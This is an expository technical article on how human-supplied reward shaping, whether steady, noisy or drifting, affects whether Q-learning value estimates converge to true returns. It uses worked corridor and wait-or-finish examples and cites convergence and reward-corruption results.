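# Why human-supplied reward shaping can stop learned value estimates from converging to the environment's true returns

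## Value estimates, returns and reward added by a person

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Many such programs keep a running estimate, for every situation and every available action, of the reward still to come. When the task itself rarely gives reward, people often watch the training and add praise or blame, which the program receives as extra reward. The estimates then include the person's reward as well as the task's, and the person's may change during training, so the estimates can settle at the wrong values or not settle at all. How much this matters depends on whether anyone needs the estimates themselves or only the resulting behaviour.

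### Returns and values

The program is the *agent*. At each step it observes a *state*, chooses an *action*, receives a number called the *reward*, and moves to another state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions in each state. Researchers usually model this process as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) defines an MDP by five components: the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving between states, a reward function R and a discount factor γ. R is the *environment reward*, which defines the task and which the designers use to judge the agent in the end.

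The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The *return* is the sum of future rewards after discounting:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A robot is in a corridor with three squares, A, B and C, and a charging dock just past C. On each square it can go forward or wait. Reaching the dock gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and every other step gives 0. With γ = 0.9, a robot that goes straight from A to the dock receives rewards of 0, 0 and 10, so its return is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. This is the *true return* because it includes only reward from the environment.

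A *Q-value* is the return to expect from taking a given action in a given state and following some policy afterwards. Q* stands for the Q-values under the best policy. For the corridor they are easy to work out by hand, because waiting once costs one extra round of discounting:

| Square | Go forward | Wait once, then act optimally |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8.1 | 7.29 |
| B | 9 | 8.1 |
| C | 10 | 9 |

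An agent that knew this table would need nothing else. It would pick the larger number in each row.

### How Q-learning finds the values, and when it does

The agent does not start with the table, and it may not know how the corridor works either. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, builds the table from experience. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the agent revises one entry:

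Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, and γ max Q(s′, a′) is the agent's current estimate of the highest return it can get from the next state, discounted by one step. Their sum is the target. The bracketed expression is the error, which is the target minus the old estimate, and the step size α is the fraction of that error the agent corrects.

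Suppose every entry starts at 0, α is 0.5 and the robot keeps walking forward. On the first trip, the entries for A and B stay at 0 because the reward there and the estimate for the next square are both 0. The target at C is 10, so its entry rises to 5. On the second trip, the target at B is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so its entry rises to 2.25. The entry for A doesn't change until the third trip, when it rises to about 1.01.

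Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge to Q* with probability 1, provided that the agent stores them in a table with one entry for each state and action and that four conditions hold:

- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- The step sizes for each entry shrink at the right rate: their sum is infinite, but the sum of their squares is finite.
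- Rewards stay within fixed bounds.
- The average reward for an action in a state depends on that state and action and on nothing else.

Steps of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on satisfy the rule about step sizes. With them, an entry with no future reward to consider is the average of the starting guess and every reward so far. Steps of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on break the rule because their total is finite, and the starting guess keeps more than half the weight forever. A constant step breaks it because the steps never shrink, so each new random reward keeps moving the estimate by the same fraction of the gap between the reward and the estimate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the rule as a balance between tracking and suppressing noise.

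The requirement of a fixed average reward is easy to miss because theorem statements seldom list it. Watkins and Dayan put it in their description of the problem. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists infinitely many visits, bounded reward and conditions on the step sizes as assumptions, but implies the fixed average reward only through the phrase "finite discounted MDP". Individual rewards can still be random. For example, a slot machine meets the requirement as long as nobody changes its odds.

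A proof by Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, makes it possible to see where the fixed average does its work. They compare the target in the update, on average, with the correct value Q*(s, a). In terms of reward (their own version uses costs), the difference has two parts:

average target − Q*(s, a) = [average reward received − average reward assumed in Q*] + γ × [average error in the next state's value]

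With a fixed reward, the first bracket is zero. The second is no larger than the worst error anywhere in the table, and multiplying by γ makes it smaller. If γ is 0.9 and the worst error is 10, the average target is off by at most 9. Repeated updates therefore reduce the error over time, and the decreasing step sizes average out the noise.

A person's feedback can violate the condition in the first bracket. If a trainer praises the step forward from A in the first minute but has stopped by the tenth, the average reward for that step has changed, and there is no longer one correct table for the estimates to approach. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) remark in *GUIDE*, a system for training agents with live human feedback, that people's criteria often change during training.

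### Training on the sum, judging on the task

*Human reward*, H, is a number that software derives from a person's praise or blame and gives to the agent during training. In *reward shaping* with human feedback, the agent learns from R + H, but its designers still judge it by the original reward R. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes shaping in general as replacing one decision problem with another that has the same states, actions and transitions. The agent trains on the problem with the added term and is evaluated on the original.

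In the Q-learning update, only the reward term changes, from r to R + H, but the agent cannot separate the two parts afterwards. Praise for a step enters the estimate for that step and then, through the discounted term, the estimates for the steps that lead to it. Najar and Chetouani likewise note that feedback in this form affects more than the last action. Even a perfectly steady trainer leaves a remainder in the first bracket of the proof, because the average reward received now includes H and the true Q* does not. The convergence theorem still applies to a steady trainer with bounded feedback, but the estimates converge to the values of the problem whose reward is R + H. Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) warn in *Policy Transfer using Reward Shaping* that changing the reward may change the task, because reward defines the task.

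People accept the risk because learning from the task reward alone can be very slow. In the corridor, the entry for the step out of square A did not change until the third trip. With fifty squares, the same forward-walking robot would need fifty trips to change the entry for its first step, and an agent that wanders at random may take very long to find the dock even once. If a trainer presses a button worth +1 as the robot leaves A, that entry rises to 0.5 on the first trip. *FRESH* (2020) justifies using human feedback on the grounds that the environment's reward can be sparse or late even where it defines the goal accurately. A person's feedback comes sooner and more often, but it is sometimes wrong.

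People can give feedback through buttons, speech, gestures or electrical recordings of brain activity, according to Najar and Chetouani's survey. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes an experiment that converted feedback into numbers crudely, counting approval as +0.5, disapproval as −0.5 and silence as 0. Zhang and colleagues instead had trainers give a continuous rating at every step by hovering a mouse over a window, and the software added the rating directly to the environment reward. In one task, a maze, finding a treasure earned +10 and each step earned −1. They recruited 50 people with no training in the tasks or algorithms, and with ten minutes of feedback the agents' success rate rose by up to 30% over ordinary reinforcement learning.

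H can also come from a person's interventions rather than deliberate praise or blame. In *Res-HIL*, Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to insert pegs and route cables while an operator stood ready to take over if its motion seemed likely to end in failure or damage. Each takeover lowers the reward of the steps just before it. The step i places back loses λρⁱ, where λ sets the size of the penalty and ρ, at most 1, sets how fast it fades. With λ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the last three steps before a takeover would lose 1, 0.5 and 0.25, counting backwards. The reduced reward, R + H, then goes into the target from which the robot learns its values. The researchers kept λ small relative to the task reward and penalised only the first few takeovers in each episode, so that the penalties would not outweigh the signal for success. This is shaping in the sense above because the robot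 was trained on R + H but evaluated on R alone, by how often it completed the task from 50 preset starting positions.

It also shows how H can drift even when the person's mood doesn't change. A motion is penalized only if the operator steps in shortly afterwards, which depends on what the robot does next. As the policy improves, the same motion in the same state should bring fewer penalties. The robot's values are also stored in neural networks rather than a table, so Watkins and Dayan's theorem wouldn't cover them even if H were fixed. The method still worked. In the researchers' ablation tests, which remove one component at a time, the penalties made training substantially more efficient, although copying the operator's corrections directly mattered more for final performance.

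### When human feedback replaces the task reward

Some of the best-known work on human feedback drops R and trains the agent on a learned human reward instead. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, in which the agent builds a model of the trainer's feedback, Ĥ(s, a), and picks the action with the highest predicted approval. The agent does not add up future approval, because Knox and Stone reason that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects. They call this "shaping" in the older sense from animal training, where a trainer rewards closer and closer approximations to the desired behaviour, and they stress that TAMER does not combine human reward with R.

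In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to tune language models, they fit a reward model to people's comparisons between outputs, then train the policy against that model. Bahrpeyma classes this as reward replacement and applies the shaping guarantees only to methods that keep R and add to it.

A TAMER agent never receives the environment's reward and does not estimate environment return, so it makes no sense to ask whether its estimates converge to the environment's true returns. An observer can still score its behaviour on some outside measure, as Knox and Stone did.

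The formula alone does not always show which case applies. In *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (2023), the agent trains on the environment reward plus a weighted term that a model learns from user feedback, which has the form R + H. But the designers suspect that R itself is wrong and want the human term to correct it. R is therefore not the final standard for the learned values, and the shift away from R's values is intended.

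### Right values and the right policy

When the agent is still judged by R, there are two things to check: whether the value estimates equal the true returns, and whether the agent ends up with the best policy for R. Accurate values are enough for a good policy, because the agent can pick the best action in each state from the table. But a good policy doesn't require accurate values, since any number of wrong tables also give the best action the highest value. Watkins and Dayan point out that Q* is unique, while several policies may be equally good.

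The corridor gives an example of each failure. At square A, the true values are 8.1 for going forward and 7.29 for waiting. Suppose human reward has pushed one robot's estimates to 18.1 and 17.29. Both are too high by 10, which would mislead anyone who used them to forecast how well the robot will do, but the robot still goes forward and earns the maximum reward. Suppose another robot's estimates are 7.6 and 7.7. Both are within 0.5 of the true values, but waiting has the higher estimate. If the estimates don't change and the robot always takes the action with the higher one, it waits at A forever and collects nothing.

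The ranking of actions within a state determines the policy. Shaping built from differences in a fixed *potential*, a number attached to each state, preserves this ranking. Bahrpeyma shows that such shaping shifts the optimal values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the same. Estimates that never settle can also preserve the ranking if the trainer's changing moods raise or lower the estimates for all actions in a state equally.

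Most experiments, including those by Zhang and colleagues and Iavorskaia and colleagues, measure success at the task. A success rate is evidence about the policy, but it doesn't show whether the value estimates match the true returns. A robot arm could insert every peg it picks up while its value estimates still include penalties from takeovers that no longer happen.

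## How a steady human bonus changes the value an agent learns

Suppose a trainer is consistent, in that the average human reward for taking action a in state s is always the same number, h(s, a), even if individual reactions vary. If the feedback is also bounded, Q-learning converges to the values for R + H. Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, proved this for an attacker who falsifies the agent's reward, provided the false reward is always the same for a given state and action. The same mathematics applies to a well-meaning trainer, so some of the most useful results about steady human reward come from security research.

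### The value of a fixed policy

An agent that never changes its policy is the easiest case. The agent receives R + H at each step, so its expected return splits in two:

learned value = true value + expected value of (h₀ + γh₁ + γ²h₂ + …)

Here h₀ is the average human reward for the action itself, h₁ is the average for the step after it, and so on. *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) uses this identity for a simulated rescue robot that earns extra reward for gaining its human partner's trust.

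In the three-square corridor, suppose a trainer gives +1 for every step forward and the robot always goes forward. From square A, it collects human reward worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, so the learned value of going forward there is 10.81 instead of the true 8.1. At C, only one step remains, so the learned value is 11 instead of 10. The error is largest at the start because more human reward lies ahead.

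If max|h| is the size of the largest average human reward, positive or negative, the added sum cannot exceed max|h| × (1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals max|h|/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, that limit is ten times max|h|. The corridor's error stays at 2.71 because the episode ends after three steps.

Some algorithms estimate the value of the agent's current policy. In the actor-critic methods that Najar and Chetouani describe, for example, one component chooses actions and another estimates how good the resulting behavior is. Q-learning instead estimates the value of the best policy, and human reward can change which policy that is.

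### The optimal values

Let Q* be the table of true optimal values and Q̃* the table that Q-learning approaches when it trains on R + H. In both tables, each entry equals the average reward for the action plus γ times the highest entry in the next state (averaged over possible next states). Let Δ be the largest difference between the two tables. Subtracting one equation from the other gives, for every state and action,

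|Q̃*(s, a) − Q*(s, a)| ≤ |h(s, a)| + γΔ

The second term is at most γΔ because, if no entry in the next state has changed by more than Δ, the highest entry there can't have changed by more than Δ either. The inequality also applies to the entry where the difference is exactly Δ. Therefore Δ ≤ max|h| + γΔ, and rearranging gives

largest error ≤ max|h| / (1 − γ)

This bound is the same as for a fixed policy. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) proves it for any two tasks that share transitions but differ in reward. Huang and Zhu reach the same bound for falsified costs.

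### An example: wait or finish

Suppose an agent is in a state with two actions. If it waits, it receives a reward of 0 and stays in the same state. If it finishes, it receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, waiting has a true value of 0.9, because the best the agent can do afterward is finish on the next step. Finishing now has a true value of 1, so the agent should finish immediately.

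Now a trainer adds a bonus of 0.05 for each wait. Waiting once and then finishing returns 0.05 + 0.9 = 0.95. The estimate for waiting is too high, but finishing immediately is still worth more, so the agent still finishes.

With a bonus of 0.2, waiting once and then finishing returns 1.1, more than the 1 from finishing immediately, and waiting longer returns even more. An agent that waits forever collects 0.2 + 0.18 + 0.162 + …, or 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2.0. The estimates converge to 2.0 for waiting and 1 for finishing, so the agent waits forever and earns nothing from the environment.

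The threshold between the two outcomes is a bonus of 0.1. If b is the bonus, waiting k times and then finishing returns

10b × (1 − 0.9ᵏ) + 0.9ᵏ = 1 + (10b − 1)(1 − 0.9ᵏ)

The factor (1 − 0.9ᵏ) grows with every wait. Its coefficient is negative when b is below 0.1, so each wait lowers the return. When b is above 0.1, each wait raises the return, so the agent does best by never stopping.

| Bonus per wait | Learned value of waiting | Learned value of finishing | Behavior | True return |
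|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 1 | Finishes | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1 | Finishes | 1 |
| 0.09 | 0.99 | 1 | Finishes | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | Tie | Between 0 and 1 |
| 0.11 | 1.1 | 1 | Waits forever | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 1 | Waits forever | 0 |

Suppose the entry for finishing is already 1, the entry for waiting is 0, the step size is 0.5, the discount factor is 0.9 and the bonus is 0.2. While finishing has the higher entry, the target for waiting is 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1. If the agent tries waiting four times while exploring, its entry rises to 0.55, 0.825, 0.96 and 1.03. Waiting now has the higher entry, so the agent chooses it even when it isn't exploring. The target for waiting now depends on waiting's own entry, and each further wait moves that entry 5% of the remaining distance to 2.0.

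### Why the learned value is not a simple sum

For a fixed policy, the learned value was the true value plus the human reward still to come. The same addition doesn't work for optimal values. The true value of waiting is 0.9. With a bonus of 0.2, an agent that waits once and then follows the true best policy collects one bonus, so the sum would be 1.1. Adding the most human reward that any policy can collect, 2.0, would give 2.9. The correct value is 2.0, which is less than 2.9 because an agent can't both wait forever and collect the reward for finishing.

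Each extra 0.01 of bonus raises the learned value of waiting by 0.01 when the bonus is below 0.1, because the agent collects it only once before finishing, and by 0.1 when the bonus is above 0.1, because the agent then collects it at every future step. Huang and Zhu prove that, in general, the values shift by the discounted sum of the added reward under the best policy, as long as that policy stays the same. When the best policy changes, so does the rate at which the values change with the bonus.

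As the bonus changes, the learned values always change smoothly, but the policy can change abruptly. Raising the bonus from 0.09 to 0.11 increases the learned value of waiting by only 0.11, but the agent's true return drops from 1 to 0.

### How much true return the agent can lose

An agent trained on R + H gives up true return only when it gains at least as much human reward in exchange. Wu, Kang and Yin (2026) prove a version of this for penalties in *IncentRL*. The argument is that the learned policy has the highest total of true return and human reward. If it earns less true return than the original best policy, it must earn at least that much more human reward.

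When all the human reward has the same sign, the loss is therefore at most max|h|/(1 − γ). This limit cannot be lowered in general, because with a bonus just above 0.1 the limit is just above 1 and the agent loses exactly 1. When the trainer both praises and punishes, the limit doubles to 2 max|h|/(1 − γ), as Barreto and colleagues derive.

*An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) builds on an earlier result by Bertsekas to show that small errors in the optimal values cannot produce arbitrarily bad behavior in an agent that picks the highest-valued action. But the loss can still be much larger than the error. With a bonus just above 0.1, the estimate for waiting is too high by only about 0.1, yet the agent loses ten times that much because it repeats the mistake at every step.

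### The action gap that keeps a policy safe

The *action gap* in a state is the difference in true value between the best action and the next best. In the wait-or-finish problem it is 0.1. Since no estimate can be off by more than max|h|/(1 − γ), the worst case is that the best action's estimate falls by that much while a rival's rises by that much. The best policy therefore survives if, in every state,

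action gap > 2 max|h| / (1 − γ)

This condition is sufficient but much stricter than necessary. In the wait-or-finish problem, it guarantees safety only for human reward smaller than 0.005, but the bonus for waiting did no harm until it reached 0.1.

The factor of 2 is needed because a trainer may penalize the better action and reward the worse one. For example, an agent at a fork chooses between two endless corridors, and the left one is truly better. The trainer gives −0.05 for every step to the left, starting with the choice itself, and +0.05 for every step to the right. With γ = 0.9, this lowers the value of going left by 0.5 and raises the value of going right by 0.5. Going left keeps the higher value only if the action gap is larger than 1, as in the formula. No tighter guarantee is possible without knowing more about what the trainer rewards.

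The security papers address the same question from the attacker's side. Huang and Zhu calculate a "robust region" around the true reward. If the altered reward stays inside this region, the attacker can never make the agent learn a chosen policy. For an attacker who wants the agent to wait, the region's radius is also 0.005. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, study an attacker who edits the rewards in a dataset before an agent learns from it. Ignoring a safety margin they add, the largest change the attacker needs to make to any one reward is between (1 − γ)/2 and (1 + γ)/2 times the target policy's worst shortfall in value. For waiting forever, that range is 0.005 to 0.095. The change needed is about 0.091 if the attacker adds it to the reward for waiting and subtracts it from the reward for finishing.

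Knowing more about the feedback allows a higher safe limit. Wu and colleagues show that the factor of 2 disappears if all the added reward has one sign, which raises the safe limit in the example to 0.01. If the trainer rewards only one wrong action in one state, the exact threshold is the return the agent loses by taking that action once. An agent that takes it and then goes back to the best policy collects one bonus and loses that return, so the action is worthwhile only if the bonus is larger than the loss. The threshold for waiting is therefore its action gap of 0.1.

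A small bonus is enough to encourage a mistake that only causes delay, because waiting one step loses only a tenth of the reward for finishing. The bonus must be larger in Ma and colleagues' two-state example, where staying put earns 1, moving to the other state earns 0, and γ is again 0.9. Moving once loses a full unit of reward, so a trainer would have to offer a bonus above 1 to encourage it in one of the states.

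When two actions tie, the action gap is zero, so no amount of human reward meets the condition. This is often harmless. In an example from Wu and colleagues, two actions both earn 1 and the agent slightly prefers one. The other action stops being optimal, but the agent still earns 1.

### When harm is most likely

The condition contains three quantities that designers can look at: the discount factor, the action gaps and the size of the feedback.

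A higher discount factor gives the agent a longer horizon. With γ = 0.99, a steady human reward can add up to 100 times its per-step size, compared with 10 times at γ = 0.9. In the wait-or-finish problem, the action gap also shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, because waiting reduces the return less. The bonus of 0.05 that was harmless at γ = 0.9 now gives waiting forever a value of 5, so the agent never finishes.

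Action gaps tend to be small far from the goal. On the first square of a fifty-square corridor, the dock's reward of 10 is worth about 0.057 after discounting, and waiting one step lowers that value by about 0.006. If a trainer gives 0.01 for each wait there, waiting forever is worth 0.1 and the robot never sets off. On the last square, the trainer would need to give more than 1 per wait to keep the robot there. This is a problem because distant rewards are one of the main reasons to ask a person for feedback.

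The size of the feedback depends on how the software turns praise into numbers, and there is no natural scale. One experiment used +0.5 per approval, which makes constant approval worth 5 when γ is 0.9 and 50 when γ is 0.99. *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* (Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues, 2015) describes the same difficulty for shaping in general, because the added reward makes no difference if its scale is too small and dominates the original reward if its scale is too large. Designers usually have to find a good scale by trial and error, which takes training time.

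The effect also depends on whether the agent can collect the reward repeatedly. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that bonuses at every step can favor longer episodes or delay the end of a task. It adds that a one-time bonus avoids this accumulation but can still change which path the agent prefers. Suppose the trainer gives 0.2 for the first wait only, and the state records whether the agent has received it. The agent then waits once, finishes, and earns a true return of 0.9. The bonus still changes the policy, but it reduces the true return by 0.1 instead of 1.

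Even a bonus that doesn't depend on the agent's actions can cause harm. If the trainer gives 0.2 at every step, finishing is worth 1.2 and waiting forever is still worth 2.0. Wu and colleagues explain that a constant penalty lowers the value of every policy equally in a task that never ends, but if the task can end, the agent can escape the penalty by finishing early. A constant bonus instead encourages the agent to delay finishing.

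The worst-case formulas can be much too pessimistic in practice. Wu and colleagues trained agents in a grid world where they had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. A formula rather than a person supplied the added reward, which was a penalty of up to about 0.07 per step that grew with the distance to the goal. With γ = 0.99, the bound would allow a loss of nearly 7, although the task's own reward is at most 1. After two million steps, the agents with the penalty succeeded 98% of the time on average, compared with 90.5% for those without it. With only three training runs per group and no reported spread, the difference could be luck, but the penalty clearly did not ruin the policy. In an automatic search for the best penalty weight, the average weight fell from 0.106 in the first round to 0.017 in the fourth.

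### Occasional feedback

Most trainers don't react to every step. If the chance of a reaction depends only on the state and action, and stays the same throughout training, the agent's estimates converge as though it had received the average bonus every time. A bonus of 0.2 on a random quarter of waits averages 0.05 per wait, so the learned value of waiting is 0.95 and the agent finishes. If the trainer gives the same bonus on 60% of waits, the average is 0.12 and the agent waits forever.

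Maity and Mitra (2024) prove the corresponding result in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* for an attacker who has a fixed probability of replacing each reward. Q-learning converges to the optimal values of a problem with the altered average reward. They also show that rare interference can cause arbitrarily large errors if the replacement rewards are large enough. In their example, one action earns d and another −d. With d = 1, an attacker who replaces only 1% of the rewards, using −299 for the good action and 299 for the bad one, changes the averages to −2 and 2, so the agent learns to prefer the bad action. Software that limits each button press to a fixed value rules out this extreme case.

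Maity and Mitra's remedy is to keep a history of the rewards for each state and action and to cut off extreme values before averaging them. If the attacker alters a fraction ε of the rewards, an error on the order of √ε remains however long the agent trains. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) proves that no algorithm can avoid an error of this order. In the more realistic setting where the agent updates only the value of the action it has just taken, the 2025 algorithm's guarantee also weakens if the agent rarely visits some states. Its 2026 successor, *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, removes that dependence.

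These methods are a poor fit for human reward because they assume that most rewards are unaltered, while an attentive trainer may give feedback on nearly every step. If praise is rare, an algorithm that discards unusual rewards may also discard the praise the trainer was there to provide.

### Noise that averages to zero

Suppose the trainer reacts to waiting at random, giving +0.2 or −0.2 with equal probability. The average is zero, so the estimate for waiting still converges to 0.9, but more slowly. If the agent averages its experience and the estimate for finishing is already 1, the typical error after n waits is 0.2/√n. After 4 waits that is 0.1, as large as the action gap, so the agent may easily prefer the wrong action. After 100 waits it is 0.02. If the reactions were ±2, the agent would need 10,000 waits to reach the same accuracy.

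For the learned values to converge to the true returns, the human bonus has to average zero for each action in each state. A trainer who gives +0.2 for every wait and −0.2 for every finish may give equal amounts of praise and blame over a session, but the bonus still biases the learned values towards waiting, and more training won't remove that bias.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, Wang, Liu and Li (2018) studied rewards that sometimes reach the agent as the wrong value. When the error rates are known, they replace each observed reward with a corrected one that equals the true reward on average. For example, if the true reward is 0 or 1 and 20% of observations are wrong, the agent counts an observed 1 as 1.33 and an observed 0 as −0.33. They prove that Q-learning then converges to the true optimal values. The correction adds variance, so the agent needs more data. Their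 upper bound on the number of samples grows by a factor of about 2.8 when 20% of observations are wrong and 25 when 40% are. At 50%, the observations carry no information and the correction is impossible.

Wang and colleagues also tested Q-learning on CartPole, a task in which the agent earns +1 for each step it keeps a pole balanced, up to 200 steps. The noise turned some of these rewards into −1. At a noise level of 30%, the average reward per step is still +0.4, so balancing for as long as possible remains the best policy, and the agents scored 134.9 on average without any correction. At 70%, the average reward is −0.4, so each extra step lowers the observed total on average, and the best policy for the observed reward is to let the pole fall. The average score dropped to 56.6 without the correction and rose to 177.6 with it. They also tried averaging recent rewards without correcting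 them. Those agents generally failed to reach the best policy, because averaging reduces noise but doesn't remove the bias.

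## Why estimates fail to settle when the feedback keeps changing

Human feedback that varies randomly around a fixed average slows Q-learning down, but there is still one correct table for it to approach. If the average changes, the correct values under R + H change too, and the agent has to keep adjusting its estimates to follow them.

Feedback can vary in four ways that are worth keeping apart. In the wait-or-finish problem, take a trainer who starts out giving an average bonus of 0.2 per wait:

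- Random noise. The trainer gives 0.4 for a random half of the waits and nothing for the others. The average stays at 0.2, so the correct value of waiting stays at 2.0.
- Slow drift. The trainer gradually gets tired, and the average slides from 0.2 to 0 over a thousand waits.
- Sudden withdrawal. The trainer leaves the room and the average drops to 0 at once.
- Reactive feedback. The trainer pays for waiting only when the agent seems reluctant to wait, so the average depends on what the agent has learned.

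Changes in the agent's own policy are a separate matter from changes in the feedback. Q-learning estimates the value of the best policy, whatever policy the agent is currently following. *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (2025) notes that people almost always run Q-learning with a policy that changes during training, although most analyses of how fast it converges assume a fixed one. Methods that estimate the value of the current policy are more affected by policy changes. Khodadadian (2026) points out in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* that their target moves with every policy change, even if the rewards stay the same.

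### After the praise stops

Suppose the estimate for waiting has reached 2.0, the estimate for finishing is 1, and the trainer leaves. The true value of waiting is 0.9, but the agent still prefers to wait. It waits, receives nothing, and computes a target of 0 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.8. That target is far too high because it contains the agent's own outdated estimate. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate falls only to 1.98. Every further wait also multiplies it by 0.99:

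estimate after n waits = 2.0 × 0.99ⁿ

The estimated value of waiting takes 69 waits to fall below 1. An agent that always chooses the higher-valued action waits all 69 times in a single episode, then finishes with a true return of about 0.0007 instead of 1.

A bigger step size can't fully solve this. Even with a step size of 1, where each update completely replaces the old estimate, the new estimate is still 0.9 times the old one, so the agent needs seven waits.

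After 69 waits, the estimate drops below 1, to 0.9997, and the agent has the right policy again but still has the wrong value. If the agent never explores, it then finishes every time and the estimate stays at 0.9997. If it does explore, the target for waiting is now 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and each wait removes a tenth of the remaining error.

Recovery is much slower if the step size shrinks over time. Suppose the step size is 1/n, where n is the number of times the agent has waited so far, and the trainer leaves at wait N. Each later wait multiplies the estimate by 1 − 0.1/n. From wait N to wait M, these factors multiply to about (N/M)^0.1, which equals one half when M/N is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The agent therefore keeps waiting until roughly wait 1,024N, or about wait 102,400 if the trainer left at wait 100.

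This somewhat overstates the problem, because with such small steps the estimate would not have reached 2.0. If the estimate for waiting starts at 0 and the trainer gives a reward of 0.2 from the beginning, it is only about 1.41 after 100 waits. Even so, undoing the effect of those 100 praised waits takes about 3,000 unpraised ones.

In the wait-or-finish problem, it would be better to erase the table and start again, because an agent starting from zeros would prefer finishing as soon as it had tried it once. Csáji and Monostori (2008), in *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments*, found the opposite in simulated factory scheduling. They let an agent learn to schedule jobs on 20 machines and then broke a machine, added one, or changed the list of jobs. Continuing from the outdated values was much more efficient than starting over. The old values were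 presumably more useful there because a broken machine leaves most of a schedule intact, whereas the trainer's departure invalidates the one preference that matters in the wait-or-finish problem.

### Tracking change and averaging out noise

Large steps shorten the recovery, but they also make each random reaction move the estimate further. The table shows both effects. Its last column uses a formula from Khodadadian and assumes that the trainer is still present and gives 0.4 for a random half of the waits.

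| Step size | Waits needed to recover after the trainer leaves | Typical error from noise while the trainer is present |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 693 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 69 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 7 | 0.46 |

Steps of 1/n remove the noise eventually, but the agent then responds more and more slowly to any change.

*Temporal Difference Updating without a Learning Rate* (2008) describes the same trade-off in an experiment that switched between two environments every 5,000 steps. Settings that quickly forgot old data adapted soon after each switch, but their estimates were then poor until the next one. Settings that forgot too slowly did badly just after each switch. The best forgetting factor for the paper's own method fell from 1 (no forgetting) to about 0.9995, at which an observation loses about two-thirds of its weight in 2,000 steps.

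Some algorithms adapt poorly to changing feedback because they are designed to converge. In *Kalman Temporal Differences* (2014), changing the rewards partway through training made the correct values ten times as large. Two established methods failed to track the new values, but a method based on the Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking quantities that change, succeeded.

When the bonus drifts steadily, the agent's estimate lags behind it. If the bonus falls evenly from 0.2 to 0 over 1,000 waits and the step size is 0.1, the bonus passes the threshold of 0.1 after 500 waits. From then on, finishing is better than waiting even when the bonus counts as reward. But the agent's estimate is still about 0.2 too high, so the agent keeps waiting until about wait 600. If the same decline takes 10,000 waits, the error is only 0.02, but the agent is still about 100 waits late. The delay is roughly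 1/(α(1 − γ)) waits however slow the drift is, where α is the step size and γ is the discount factor.

The limit on the effect of a steady bonus also applies to each change in the feedback. *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if the update rule shifts by at most d from one step to the next, the correct values shift by at most d/(1 − γ).

Khodadadian combines these effects in one bound for an agent that estimates the value of a fixed policy. For a single state and independent noise, the bound is

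total squared error ≤ E²/(α(1 − γ)) + ασ²T/((1 − γ)(2 − α(1 − γ))) + V/(α²(1 − γ)²)

E is the initial error, σ² is the variance of the noise, T is the number of steps, and V is the sum of the squared changes in the correct value. A larger α reduces the parts due to the initial error and the changes in the correct value, but increases the part due to noise.

Because V sums squared changes, one jump raises it far more than the same total change made in small steps. When a 0.2 bonus ends, the correct value for an agent that always waits falls from 2.0 to 0. V is 4 if the fall happens at once and about 0.0004 if it is spread evenly over 10,000 waits. With noise of 0.2 per reaction and an accurate starting estimate, Khodadadian's formula for the best step size gives 0.58 for the jump and 0.027 for the gradual change. A designer who doesn't know whether the trainer will tire slowly or leave suddenly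 therefore can't know which step size to use.

More sophisticated averaging can't avoid this trade-off. Khodadadian proves that, for a simple model with Gaussian noise and a moderate amount of movement, no estimator can improve on a well-chosen constant step size by more than a constant factor, even if it uses future data. That guarantee is loose, though, because the proven upper and lower limits differ by a factor of about 8,000.

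A trainer's moods fall between noise and drift. A trainer who is grumpy for a few minutes gives a run of low reactions, which is harder to average out than independent errors. If the correlation between reactions is 0.9 from one step to the next and fades geometrically after that, the noise part of the bound grows by a factor of 19. An agent averages over the moods if its step size is small but follows them if it is large.

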